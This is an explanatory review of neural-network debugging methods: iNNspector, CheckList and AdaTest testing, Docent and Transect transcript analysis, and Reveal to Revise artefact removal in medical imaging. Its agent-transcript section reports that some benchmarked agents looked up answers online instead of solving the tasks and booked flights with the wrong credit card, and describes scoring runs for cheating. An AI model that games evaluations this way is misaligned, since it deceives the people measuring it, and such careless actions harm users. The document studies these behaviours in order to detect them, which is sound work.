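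*iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) defines debugging as finding and fixing errors in a model's architecture, behaviour or training data, during training or afterwards. The developer does this by repeatedly correcting her understanding of the model as she examines its structure, settings, scores, learned features, activations and outputs. This definition treats understanding, diagnosis and refinement as parts of one activity, but it doesn't include checking that a fix leaves other behaviour intact. Some later systems let software agents run several of these stages by themselves.

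Before designing the system, they interviewed three developers about their habits. Only one debugged models systematically, and only occasionally. The others relied on trial and error, switched to a different architecture or sometimes applied an explanation method to single examples. All three started from published architectures and tracked their versions with makeshift methods such as file names and folders, and some saw no need for more. One developer, asked about inspecting neurons to choose the size of one part of a generative network, answered, "in a GAN, always use 100."

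Careless mistakes frustrated them most. One had put the wrong function on a network's last layer, so the network couldn't learn its task. Others had mixed up the order of indices or forgotten to convert timestamps. Such errors are hard to find because a network adapts to almost any data, so the program doesn't stop with an error message and the results often get only slightly worse.

### From a family tree to single neurons

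iNNspector is built around a graph that the user can view at three levels. The top level shows all the models of an experiment as a family tree, with an arrow from each model to each version the developer derived from it. The thickness of an arrow shows how much the number of learned values changed. Double-clicking a model opens the middle level, which shows its layers and the operations inside each layer. Double-clicking a layer opens the lowest level, which shows individual neurons and the strongest weights connecting them to the previous layer.

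At each level, the user picks a tool from a toolbox and applies it to a model, layer or neuron. The result, such as a chart of accuracy or a histogram of activations, appears in a panel beside the graph. It stays there when the user moves to another level, so she can compare layers from different models side by side, and a button takes her back to where the chart came from. An early version attached the charts to the graph, but the graph became crowded and there was no good place for a chart whose layer was out of view.

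This shared workspace removes the boundary between explAIner's tabs. It shows architecture and activations on the same screen, and the user can open a tool without first deciding whether she is understanding or diagnosing the network.

iNNspector also helps users find unusual layers. It computes statistics for each layer's weights and activations, such as the variance and the skew (how lopsided a distribution is), and colours the graph from blue for low values to red for high ones. It also applies these colours to the higher levels, so a model with a strange layer stands out in the family tree. This partly provides the automatic suggestions that an engineer at Facebook had wanted from ActiVis, although iNNspector suggests layers and models rather than subsets of the data. An unusual distribution is not necessarily harmful, and a network that has learned a shortcut may have ordinary statistics.

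The family tree tracks provenance by recording which model came from which, whereas explAIner's cards recorded what the user had noticed. The developer names each new version's parent by adding a few lines to its code, or has a tool called Branch Model add them. She still edits and trains the new version in Python. iNNspector also has a tool for notes, but the record includes the reasons for a change only if she writes them down.

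### Balancing speed, accuracy and two kinds of loss

Spinner and colleagues present three use cases based on what developers told them. In the first, a developer needs an image classifier for a small device with little memory. His initial model reaches 88% accuracy after 20 passes through the training data, and he trains several variants. At the top level, he compares their accuracy, running time and size on disk, then chooses between two candidates by checking which overfits less.

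He then looks at its layers. The weights in the second layer spread out more and more during training, while many of those in the third stay close to zero. He infers that the second layer is too narrow and limits the information that passes through, so he shifts capacity between the two layers. Spinner and colleagues report that the next models perform better but give no figures.

The second use case concerns a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images. Its encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that code. After training, a user can produce new images by feeding random codes to the decoder. This works only if the codes of real images roughly follow the distribution she draws the random codes from, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

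For each number in the code, the encoder therefore outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss measures how far the rebuilt image differs from the original. The other loss, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the code departs from the bell curve. For one number in the code it is

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

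which is zero when μ = 0 and σ² = 1. No formula gives the right balance between the two losses, because it depends on the data, the model and what looks good to a person. The developer trains several versions and compares them in iNNspector. With a 25:75 balance between reconstruction and KL loss, the latent activations have a variance of 2.02. With a 90:10 balance, the variance is 12.38, so random codes would suit the first model better. That is what anyone would expect from giving the KL loss more weight. The tool helps the developer see how large the effect is.

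### A misplaced ReLU

In the third use case, the developer can't find weights that give both good rebuilt images and a good distribution of the codes. He has noticed that the latent activations are strongly skewed, so he colours the family tree by skew. Two layers, z_mean and z_log_var, stand out. They produce the mean and the logarithm of the variance for each number in the code.

He opens the model and draws a histogram, which contains only positive activations. A bell curve around zero should have about as many negative values as positive ones. He then looks at the operations inside the layer and finds the cause, a ReLU that replaces every negative value with zero. He had carelessly added it when he defined the layer. He branches off a new model, removes the ReLU and trains the new version. Spinner and colleagues state that retraining proves the refinement successful.

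The formula for the KL loss shows why no balance between the two losses could have worked. With the ReLU on both layers, neither the mean nor ln σ² can fall below 0, so the variance can't fall below 1. For the decoder to tell two images apart, their codes should overlap as little as possible. Suppose their means lie four standard deviations apart. With the ReLU, the KL loss is lowest when the means are 0 and 4 and σ = 1, which gives 0 for one image and 8 for the other, or 4 on average. Without the ReLU, the encoder can use means of −0.5 and 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and the loss is only about 1.04 for each image. The faulty network can produce sharp images only by badly distorting the code, and changing the weights of the two losses doesn't remove that constraint.

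This diagnosis connects a symptom with a cause in the architecture, which a heatmap over the input pixels could hardly have revealed. A developer outside the study told Spinner and colleagues about a similar real case. He had struggled with poor images from such a network and found a leaky ReLU in the latent layer only after hours of searching. Leaky ReLU was the remedy in one of the CNNVis experiments, but it distorts a layer whose output should follow a bell curve.

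### Four participants, and two versions to compare

Spinner and colleagues then asked four people to work through the use cases in sessions of about two hours. All had studied information science to master's level, and three had several years of experience with deep learning. Two had also taken part in the earlier interviews, and their wishes had shaped the design. As in the explAIner study, the models were small networks trained on MNIST, and a researcher was present to help.

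All four reached the goals of the first two use cases in 22 to 40 minutes. The fastest was the least experienced and analysed the models less deeply than the others, but he drew the same conclusions.

The ReLU case was optional, and it was easier than the one in the story because participants received both the faulty model and the version without the ReLU. They had to work out what had changed and why it helped. They focused on comparing the two architectures and found the difference, which a line-by-line comparison of the code would also have shown. The study therefore didn't test whether people can discover the fault from skewed activations when they have only the faulty model.

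The participants also didn't see much improvement in the repaired model. Spinner and colleagues suggest that both versions produced rather blurry images because the latent code had only ten numbers. That may be right, but the only outside test of the repair didn't confirm that it worked, and they report no reconstruction or KL loss for the two versions that could show whether it did.

The participants' opinions of iNNspector were mostly favourable. They agreed that it made their experiment data much easier to access, and the three with the most experience said they would probably use it in their own work. Three of the four also found it complex and thought users would need training. One worried about mental overload because iNNspector showed many things at once, while his usual notebooks showed them one after another. This is a drawback of the shared workspace that explAIner's tabs had partly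 avoided.

Neither study had a comparison group. Participants in the iNNspector study relied on memory to rate the program against their usual way of working, and didn't perform the tasks both ways. One first thought he would have done equally well with his usual tools, then changed his mind, but the study didn't measure which view was right. A stronger test would give two groups the same network with a planted fault, one group using iNNspector and the other their usual tools, then compare how many people in each group found the cause and how well their repaired models did on held-out data.

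The small networks are a further limitation. An MNIST classifier can often be trained in half a minute, so trial and error, the method these tools are supposed to replace, takes very little time. Diagnostic tools should be more useful for networks that take days to train, but those networks also have far more layers to inspect. Several participants in the iNNspector study pointed out that both the family tree and the graph of layers could grow too large to manage.

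### Seventy gigabytes for eighteen small models

Storage is likely to become a problem sooner. iNNspector can show activations from any point in training because it saves them in advance, together with the weights and a sample of test images. Spinner and colleagues trained eight classifiers and ten autoencoders on MNIST for their use cases and saved each model eleven times. The files took up about 70 gigabytes, or roughly 350 megabytes per saved version.

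The iNNspector paper argues that most of the space goes to checkpoints, the snapshots of a model that developers usually keep anyway. This seems doubtful for small networks. If the numbers in the name of one classifier, "MNIST Dense (200, 100)", refer to its hidden layers, it has about 178,000 learned values, which fit into less than a megabyte. The autoencoders and convolutional models may be bigger, but much of the 350 megabytes probably consists of the activations that iNNspector adds.

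Spinner and colleagues describe two ways to save space. The program can store only summaries, such as averages, but then the developer can't later look up details that the summaries leave out. Or it can compute activations when she asks for them, which makes it slower to respond.

Focusing on architecture also becomes less useful for large language models. Most of them share the same basic design, and Spinner argues that the quality of their training data increasingly sets them apart. He concludes that developers debugging these models should pay less attention to the architecture and more to what goes in and what comes out.

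## Finding faults by writing tests: CheckList and AdaTest

Software engineers have long tested programs by examining their inputs and outputs, as Spinner recommends for large language models. In behavioural, or black-box, testing, the tester chooses inputs, writes down what the program should do with each one and compares that with what it does, without reading the code. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to models that process language, in a method called CheckList. It needs no weights, activations or training data, so a tester can use it on another company's model through a paid web service.

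### A grid of capabilities and tests

CheckList gives the tester a grid to fill in. Each row is a capability that most language tasks require, such as knowing the important words, coping with typos, recognizing names, following the order of events or handling negation. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities and expect users to add their own. Each column is one of three kinds of test. The grid is meant to remind testers of combinations they would otherwise forget. Some cells stay empty because no sensible test fits them.

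A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples, with known answers, that test one behaviour. For example, a tester might check whether a classifier that labels short texts as positive, negative or neutral can handle negation. The tester writes a template, "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", with a list of words for each gap, and the program generates every combination. Five negations, ten verbs and eight things would give 400 sentences like "I didn't love the food", all of which the classifier should label negative. Google's sentiment classifier got 76.4% of such sentences wrong.

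An invariance test changes an input in a way that shouldn't matter and checks that the prediction stays the same. For instance, the tester takes real tweets to airlines and replaces one place name with another, such as Cuba with Canada. A tweet counts as a failure if the prediction changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1. Google's classifier failed on 20.8% of the tweets.

A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should affect the output in a known direction. If s(x) is the sentiment score of tweet x, and x′ is the same tweet with "You are lame." added at the end, the test requires that

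s(x′) ≤ s(x) + 0.1.

The tweet may not become more positive, apart from a small margin for fluctuations. Google's classifier failed this test on 34.6% of the tweets.

Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs of the same model, so nobody has to label the tweets. An invariance test for the classifier of cows and camels could use pictures of the same cow on grass and on sand. It would expose the shortcut without anyone having to inspect the model's neurons.

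Templates are only as varied as the words that fill them, so CheckList uses the language model RoBERTa to suggest more words. For the gap in "I really … the flight", RoBERTa suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the tester sorts them into reusable lists of positive and negative words.

### High scores and simple failures

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment classifiers that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019. They also tested two research models after fine-tuning them on film reviews: BERT, which scored 92.7% on the reviews, and RoBERTa, which scored 94.8%. The table gives the share of cases that each model failed.

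| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| Different place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
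| Added negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| "That is a private aircraft." (neutral) | 0.0% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 94.6% | 81.8% |

These rates show that a model can score well and still lack a basic skill. About 18% of the film reviews in the validation data contain a negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of those correctly, yet it failed on most test sentences with a negation at the end. The reviews probably contain other clues to the verdict that a short template sentence lacks. The rates don't measure how often customers met an error, because Ribeiro and colleagues chose to present tests with high failure rates, and few tweets follow such templates.

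Comparing a pair of tests can also point to a shortcut the model has learned. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a larger version of BERT that answers questions about a passage and scores 93.2 out of 100 on a standard benchmark. They gave it passages like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who is a doctor. When the woman was the doctor, the model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time, but when the man was the doctor, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. A model that just ignored the word "not" would fail about equally often in both cases, so this one had apparently learned to connect doctors with men. The pattern was reversed for secretaries, with the model wrongly choosing the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%.

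### Two studies with users

Ribeiro and colleagues then invited the team behind Microsoft's classifier to a session of about five hours. The team already had its own benchmarks for problems such as negation and emojis, and added new examples whenever it fixed a bug. With CheckList it came up with roughly 30 tests, and the researchers helped to implement about 20 of them. The team found many bugs it hadn't known about and planned to fix them in the next version. This is encouraging, since the product had already been through many rounds of testing. But Ribeiro and colleagues don't report the number of bugs, and the team might have found some in five hours of testing with any method.

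The second CheckList study had a comparison group, which the studies of explAIner and iNNspector lacked. Eighteen people with experience in natural language processing had two hours, including instructions, to test a model that decides whether two questions are duplicates. Six worked unaided, six received CheckList's list of capabilities, and six received the list along with the templates and word suggestions. All participants wrote only minimum functionality tests. They rated the severity of each failure from 1 to 5, where 3 meant a bug worth investigating and fixing.

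| Average per person | Unaided | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated 3 or higher | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list, which is a page of advice. Templates multiplied the examples in each test by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, which is small compared with the variation within groups of six. People who know what to look for evidently find more bugs, even with a handful of examples. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found themselves, which could have inflated the counts, but a new rater who had written no tests gave nearly identical totals.

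### A language model that proposes the tests

CheckList relies on a person to imagine what might go wrong. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, a tool that uses a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-3, for much of this work. AdaTest has an inner loop for finding failures and an outer loop for repairing them.

A test in AdaTest consists of an input and an expectation, such as that the classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative. Each test receives a score that rises as the target model comes closer to failing it, for example the probability the model gives to "negative". The user keeps her tests in a tree of topics and subtopics. One round of the inner loop goes like this:

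1. The user opens a topic that already holds a few tests. They may all be tests that the target model passes.
2. AdaTest combines several of them, usually seven, into a prompt for GPT-3. It tends to put those with the highest failure scores near the end, where they influence GPT-3's output more.
3. GPT-3 writes between 25 and 150 new tests in the same style.
4. AdaTest runs them through the target model and sorts them by failure score.
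5. The user reads the top few, keeps the valid ones and groups them into subtopics. Her choices go into the next prompt.

Ribeiro and Lundberg began one session with CheckList sentences about identity that had revealed no failures of this kind in commercial classifiers. In the first round, GPT-3 generated "I am a racial minority", which Microsoft's classifier labelled negative. GPT-3 also generated a test in which "I am tired of being silenced" should not be labelled negative. The user rejected this test because the classifier was right to label the sentence negative. She then opened a subtopic on immigration, where the classifier had so far only come close to failing, and the next round produced clearer failures.

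The loop works because small changes in wording can add up. One user accepted a series of complaints that began with "This is not good", to which the classifier gave a 0% probability of being positive. The probability rose to 28% for a sentence about pizza that wasn't any good, 60% for one about Thai escargot, a subject few people would think to test, and 94% for the last, "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

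### More failures per minute

To compare AdaTest with CheckList, Ribeiro and Lundberg recruited ten people with a background in machine learning. Each did eight tasks of eight minutes, four with each tool, testing either Microsoft's sentiment classifier or a model that completes sentences. Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Someone found fewer with AdaTest in only one case, and the difference was a single test.

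The conditions favoured AdaTest somewhat. Participants received a topic and four sample tests at the start of each task, so CheckList's list of capabilities, which had helped most in the earlier study, was of little use. The study also counted failures, though ten failures can have one cause. Ribeiro and Lundberg removed near-duplicates, but the classifier's errors on sentences as similar as "I really like this place" and "Everything was freaking sensational" might still come from the same fault.

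In a second study, 24 Americans without technical training tested Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity. Half called themselves progressive and half conservative. They looked for political statements that they considered appropriate to post but that the model labelled toxic. They spent five minutes with an interface that showed the model's prediction as they typed, then ten minutes with AdaTest, where they found about ten times as many failures per minute. Since AdaTest always came second, practice may explain part of the increase, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it could account for a factor of 2.5 at most.

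Participants also wrote statements on behalf of the other political side. Six other people then checked whether they could imagine posting the statements for their own side, and they approved those written by real members of that side twice as often as those written by people from the other side. This difference matters because in AdaTest the user decides what counts as a fault. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a successor to AdaTest that adds a "Not sure" button for outputs the user can't judge.

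### Repairing the model and testing it again

Because an accepted test is also a labelled example, the user can fine-tune the target model on her tests in the outer loop. She can't then use the same tests to check the result, so she runs the inner loop again to look for new failures.

This second search is necessary because the model often learns a shortcut from the first repair. Ribeiro and Lundberg fine-tuned a sentiment model on neutral statements about immigration that it had labelled negative. The model then often predicted "neutral" for anything about immigration, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". After they added negative statements to the tests and trained the model again, it classified both kinds correctly.

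The same thing happened with duplicate questions. One topic contained pairs such as "How do I become more patient" and "How do I become less irritable", which mean the same thing. After training on them, the model also treated questions as duplicates when one had "more" before a word and the other had "more" before its opposite. It even matched unrelated words, as in "more British" and "less American". None of CheckList's existing tests covered exactly these mistakes.

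Ribeiro and Lundberg measured the effect of such repairs on two RoBERTa models, one for detecting duplicate questions and one for sentiment. They used the published CheckList tests and counted a topic as failed if the model got more than 20% of its examples wrong. Before any repair, the duplicate-question model failed 22 of 53 topics and the sentiment model failed 11 of 39. For six of the worst topics in each task, they prepared one set of repair data with 50 CheckList examples per topic and another with AdaTest, which they ran until new failures were hard to find. AdaTest took about three rounds per topic and gave an average of 42 tests for duplicate questions, compared with four rounds and 56 tests for sentiment. They mixed each set with an equal amount of the original training data to keep the models from forgetting what they knew.

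In the vast majority of cases the AdaTest data fixed the chosen topics and several others without breaking any. The CheckList data often pushed other topics over the 20% line. After training on all six topics, the models had these accuracies:

| Data | Before repair | CheckList data | AdaTest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, usual validation set | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Duplicate questions, PAWS (a harder set) | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
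| Sentiment, usual validation set | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Sentiment, DynaSent (a harder set) | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

One-shot evaluation on the usual validation sets would have favoured the unrepaired models. Repair lowered accuracy there by 0.8 points on duplicate questions, a small but statistically significant loss, and by 1.0 point on sentiment, which was not significant. Ribeiro and Lundberg call these effects negligible or not significant. The gains on the harder sets are larger, but 53.8% accuracy on a yes-or-no question is still little better than random guessing.

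The evidence for testing again after each repair is stronger than the evidence for the quality of the final models. When Ribeiro and Lundberg trained only on tests from the first round, the repairs also tended to cause failures on other topics. Results were similar with up to 500 examples from the CheckList data, so the number of examples alone doesn't explain these failures. Finding each new shortcut and adding examples that contradict it seems to have helped. However, Ribeiro and Lundberg ran these repairs themselves, and they acknowledge that all their test sets may have missed some new bugs.

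A team at a software company was building a model to detect tasks in emails and meeting notes. It had already used CheckList to find bugs and GPT-3 to write training data to fix them. With AdaTest, two members found many more bugs in an hour, including false alarms the team believed it had fixed, on sentences like "John will wait for the decision". One of them then spent about three hours fixing bugs. A fix for "the experiment will be run next week" made the model treat "the event will be attended by the dean" as a task, and the next round of repairs corrected that.

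Ribeiro and Lundberg labelled two new datasets from sources the team hadn't used for training. They measured F1, which combines precision P (the share of detected tasks that are real) and recall R (the share of real tasks that the model detects):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

On a scale of 0 to 100, the original model scored 51.4 and 54.4 on the two datasets. The team's earlier GPT-3 data had raised these scores to 65.6 and 66.0, and the AdaTest data raised them to 77.3 and 76.5. These results come from one team and one model, but the data were new, and the team had already tried hard to achieve the same thing by other means.

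### Repair without a known cause

AdaTest combines diagnosis with repair. Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* presents it as an advantage that tests that expose a bug can also help to fix it. The workflow skips the understanding stage and does only half of diagnosis, because a topic in the test tree describes which inputs fail but not why.

That is often enough. The task-detection team needed a model that recognized tasks, and didn't need to know which neurons had responded to the word "wait". Looking inside a network doesn't guarantee finding the cause either, as the expert's uncertain explanation of DeepCNN showed. Invariance tests do establish one kind of cause. If changing only the place name changes the label, the label depends on the place name.

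Not knowing a fault's cause matters most when the remedy is something other than more examples. In the CheckList results, BERT failed 94.6% of the neutral sentences and Google's classifier failed 7.6%. BERT and the other research models had been trained on film reviews labelled only positive or negative, so Ribeiro and colleagues had to treat probabilities between one third and two thirds as neutral. The natural remedy for BERT is a third label and new training data, whereas the cause of Google's failures remains unknown. A tester who knew only the failure rates might see the same weakness in different degrees and fine-tune both models in the same way.

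Faults in the architecture are even harder to fix. Behavioural tests of the autoencoder with the misplaced ReLU would have revealed poor images, but fine-tuning could not have let negative values through that layer. Ribeiro and colleagues say that CheckList can't directly address problems such as wrong labels, annotators' biases, or mix-ups between versions of the data.

Someone who doesn't know the cause of a fault also can't predict how far it extends. If a team found that its classifier rated text about immigrants as negative because of one batch of mislabelled comments, it could check what else was in the batch. Without that knowledge, the team has to keep testing until new failures become hard to find, and when that happens depends on the tester's patience and on which tests the language model proposes. A fault with a rare trigger, such as an unusual product name, could go undetected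 through many rounds of testing.

Better search narrows this gap for images. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, a similar loop in which the user describes a group of pictures in words and the program retrieves matching ones from a huge public collection. A user could ask for cows on sand even if no dataset records what the cows are standing on, but as with ActiVis, she would have to think of sand first.

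### Searching the transcripts of agents

CheckList and AdaTest suit models that give short answers to short inputs. Language models now often work as agents, with software that lets them use tools, read the results and continue for many steps. *Analyzing long agent transcripts* reports that the record of one run, or transcript, can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words). Benchmarks supply plenty of agent failures, and the difficulty is reading the transcripts.

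*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented Docent, a tool from the research organization Transluce, as a way to find broken tasks, unexpected behaviour and faults in the scaffold, the software around the model. In Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026), the developers used it to investigate why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored lower on Terminal-Bench than the older GPT-5 Codex. Terminal-Bench measures how well models carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. With the same scaffold, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 36.9% and GPT-5 Codex scored 43.4%.

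The developers ran the benchmark again and found a larger gap, 11.4 percentage points. They then paired each failed run with the other model's successful run on the same task, which gave more than 100 pairs, and had a language model explain each failure. The summaries suggested that the newer model kept running out of time during long operations such as installing software or cracking passwords. The developers counted timeouts and found them in 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. The models' instructions didn't mention a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one was ahead by 7 points.

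Transluce is right to say only that timeouts "probably" explain the drop. Excluding tasks with timeouts leaves the quicker ones, and the newer model may be better at those. Rerunning the benchmark with a longer limit would be a more direct test. Still, the search found a possible cause in the evaluation as well as a list of failures. If timeouts are the cause, fine-tuning the model on the failed tasks would not address the problem.

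Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that the language model agent reading the transcripts may misread data or pick examples that fit a misleading story. Docent now shows users each planned step for approval before running it, and links claims about a transcript to the passages that support them. In one demonstration, it selected 200 successful runs from a programming benchmark, had a model score each from 1 to 10 for signs of cheating, and found real cases within about 15 minutes. Users can turn off approval, but must then check the work afterwards.

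Researchers outside Transluce have also found the tool useful. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes using Docent to analyze four benchmarks. Some agents had looked up the answers online instead of solving the tasks, and others had done things that would be disastrous in a real product, such as booking flights with the wrong credit card. A success score would not reveal that an agent had looked up an answer, since a copied answer counts as correct.

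Finding a pattern in a transcript is easier than showing that a label for it is right. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that places an agent's actions, token use and delegated work on one timeline. A language model labels each phase once or repeatedly, or several different models label it. Pilditch and colleagues stress that agreement between these judges shows only that a label is consistent. Checking whether it is correct requires comparing it with a reliable standard, usually a human expert's judgement.

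Pilditch and colleagues tried Transect on a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to produce a machine-learning paper. The run generated about 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work the agent delegated to 79 helpers. Most of the activity went into operations and writing, with little sign of a sustained period of forming hypotheses. That might reflect the model, or the instructions, tools and helpers it worked with, and they note that separating these influences takes further evidence.

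## Removing misleading cues from medical image classifiers: Reveal to Revise

Testing a model from the outside works best when someone, or a language model, can guess what might go wrong. Another approach is to explain thousands of predictions, group similar explanations and look for groups that make no sense. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy).

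SpRAy uses heatmaps made with LRP, as in the explAIner example of the misread seven. Each pixel's share of the score is its relevance R, and the relevances add up to the model's output:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x).

The program computes a heatmap for every image of a class and groups the heatmaps by spectral clustering, which links similar items and splits the set where the links are weak. A person then looks at some images from each group and judges whether the model used relevant features to classify them.

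Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images. One group of heatmaps centred on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other surroundings of the sport. Two more groups, one of portrait and one of landscape photographs, centred on a small text tag left by the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried this tag, which had gone unnoticed. The classifier's confidence that an image showed a horse fell sharply when they cut the tag out. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its label from car to horse.

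The classifier that relied on the watermark was an older kind of model, not a neural network. A neural network trained on the same photographs also scored very well, but it relied on the horse and rider, and removing the watermark hardly affected it. However, it had learned a different shortcut, recognizing aeroplanes partly by the padding around the image. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders, and around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Researchers missed this shortcut when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes, and found it only when SpRAy separated the aeroplane heatmaps into distinct groups.

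### Finding a plaster beside a mole

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy with Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a family of methods for removing such cues. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) then combined detection and removal in a four-step cycle. The user finds a misleading artefact, labels and locates it in the images, corrects the model and measures the result, then repeats the cycle until no more artefacts turn up.

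Reveal to Revise tests the cycle on two medical datasets. ISIC 2019 contains 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight classes, including melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Colourful plasters appear mostly in photographs of harmless moles, so a network can learn to treat a plaster as evidence against cancer. The other dataset contains 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, which a network sorts into five bands by estimated bone age.

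Pahde and colleagues looked for artefacts by running SpRAy on the relevances of neurons inside the network, and by using concept relevance propagation (CRP), which shows what a single neuron contributes. While CNNVis displayed the image patches that activated a neuron most strongly, CRP selects the images in which the neuron mattered most to the prediction and darkens the parts of each image that didn't matter. For some neurons, only plasters, rulers or a dermatologist's pen marks remained visible.

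In the hand X-rays, CRP revealed a shortcut that SpRAy had missed. Radiologists place a lead letter "L" beside the hand to mark the side of the body. The dataset's makers scaled all hands to about the same size, so the letter looks larger beside a small child's hand. A network can therefore estimate age from the size of the letter without using the bones.

### From a few examples to a direction and a mask

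The images in a suspicious cluster, or those that CRP selects for a suspicious neuron, serve as labelled examples of the artefact. Pahde and colleagues record a layer's activations for these images and for images without the artefact, then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's weights define a direction in activation space, called a concept activation vector. A high value along this direction suggests that the image contains the artefact, such as a plaster.

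The same direction helps to locate the plaster. The program multiplies each neuron's activation by its weight in the vector and uses LRP to trace the products back to the pixels. The resulting heatmap shows which pixels led the layer to detect a plaster, regardless of the diagnosis. Applying a threshold turns the heatmap into a mask, so the user can cut the plaster out of the photograph without outlining it by hand.

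### Penalizing a region or removing a direction

Given masks, one way to correct the network is Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), an existing method that trains it further with a penalty. If L is the ordinary loss and M is the set of pixels under the mask, the original version minimizes

L + λ · Σ (∂L/∂xₚ)², summed over the pixels p in M.

The derivative measures how strongly a small change in pixel p would affect the loss, so the penalty is larger when the network is more sensitive to the plaster. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Pahde and colleagues used a variant that they found more stable, and chose λ on validation images kept separate from the final test set. They retrained only the last dense layers, for ten passes through the data.

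Projection, one of the ClArC methods, is a form of steering and needs no training. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, write it as

a′ = a − v vᵀ(a − z),

where a is the vector of activations, v is the artefact direction with length 1, and z is the average activation vector of images without the artefact. The product vᵀ(a − z) measures how far the image lies from that average along v, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. Suppose images without plasters average 1 along v, while a photograph with a plaster has a value of 6. After the correction its value is 1. But a plaster-free photograph of a melanoma on pale skin with a value of 3 also ends up at 1. If the direction carries any information about the lesion, the network loses it.

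### Testing on contaminated images

To measure how well the repair worked, Pahde and colleagues cut plasters out of affected photographs and pasted them onto test images of every class. Plasters then no longer predict the diagnosis, so a network that relies on them should make more mistakes. They also tested each network on the original images and calculated the share of LRP relevance on the artefact. For a controlled comparison, they trained other networks on data in which 10% of the melanoma photographs contained the words "Clever Hans". The table shows the results for RRR.

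| Network | Artefact | Accuracy, contaminated images | Accuracy, original images | Relevance on artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | plaster | 71.5% → 74.4% | 80.1% → 78.0% | 45.5% → 14.3% |
| ResNet-18 | plaster | 76.8% → 77.1% | 83.3% → 83.4% | 33.1% → 30.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | plaster | 80.1% → 80.1% | 85.4% → 84.6% | 45.6% → 34.5% |
| VGG-16 | inserted text | 19.1% → 32.4% | 86.9% → 85.4% | 76.3% → 12.0% |
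| ResNet-18 | inserted text | 35.6% → 75.7% | 89.5% → 84.8% | 37.6% → 16.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | inserted text | 30.2% → 65.9% | 90.8% → 89.8% | 63.9% → 24.6% |

The repair clearly worked against the inserted text in two of the three networks, though these lost 1.0 and 4.7 points on the original images. The evidence that it works on real plasters is much weaker. The test set has about 2,500 photographs, so ResNet-18's 0.3-point gain is about eight photographs. Only VGG-16 improved noticeably, by 2.9 points, and it lost 2.1 points on the original images.

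Even a perfect repair might not close the gap between the two test sets, because a pasted plaster can hide part of the lesion, as Pahde and colleagues acknowledge. Pasting a same-sized patch of bare skin in the same place would show how much the covering alone lowers accuracy. *RoentMod* (2025) describes another way to make test images, in which an image generator edits a chest X-ray according to a text instruction, ideally changing only one feature.

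The test may also miss the same parts of a real artefact as the repair, because the same localization method supplies both the training masks and the cut-outs for testing. If it captured only the bright centre of a plaster, neither the penalty nor the test would cover the edge.

Developers need to test a repaired network on contaminated images, because heatmaps alone can make a successful repair look like a failure. Another ClArC method adds the artefact direction to every image's activations during further training, so that the artefact no longer predicts the class. This raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on images with the inserted text from 30.2% to 79.4%, but the share of relevance that heatmaps assigned to the text also rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the method encourages the network to develop other strategies without directly penalizing the old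 one.

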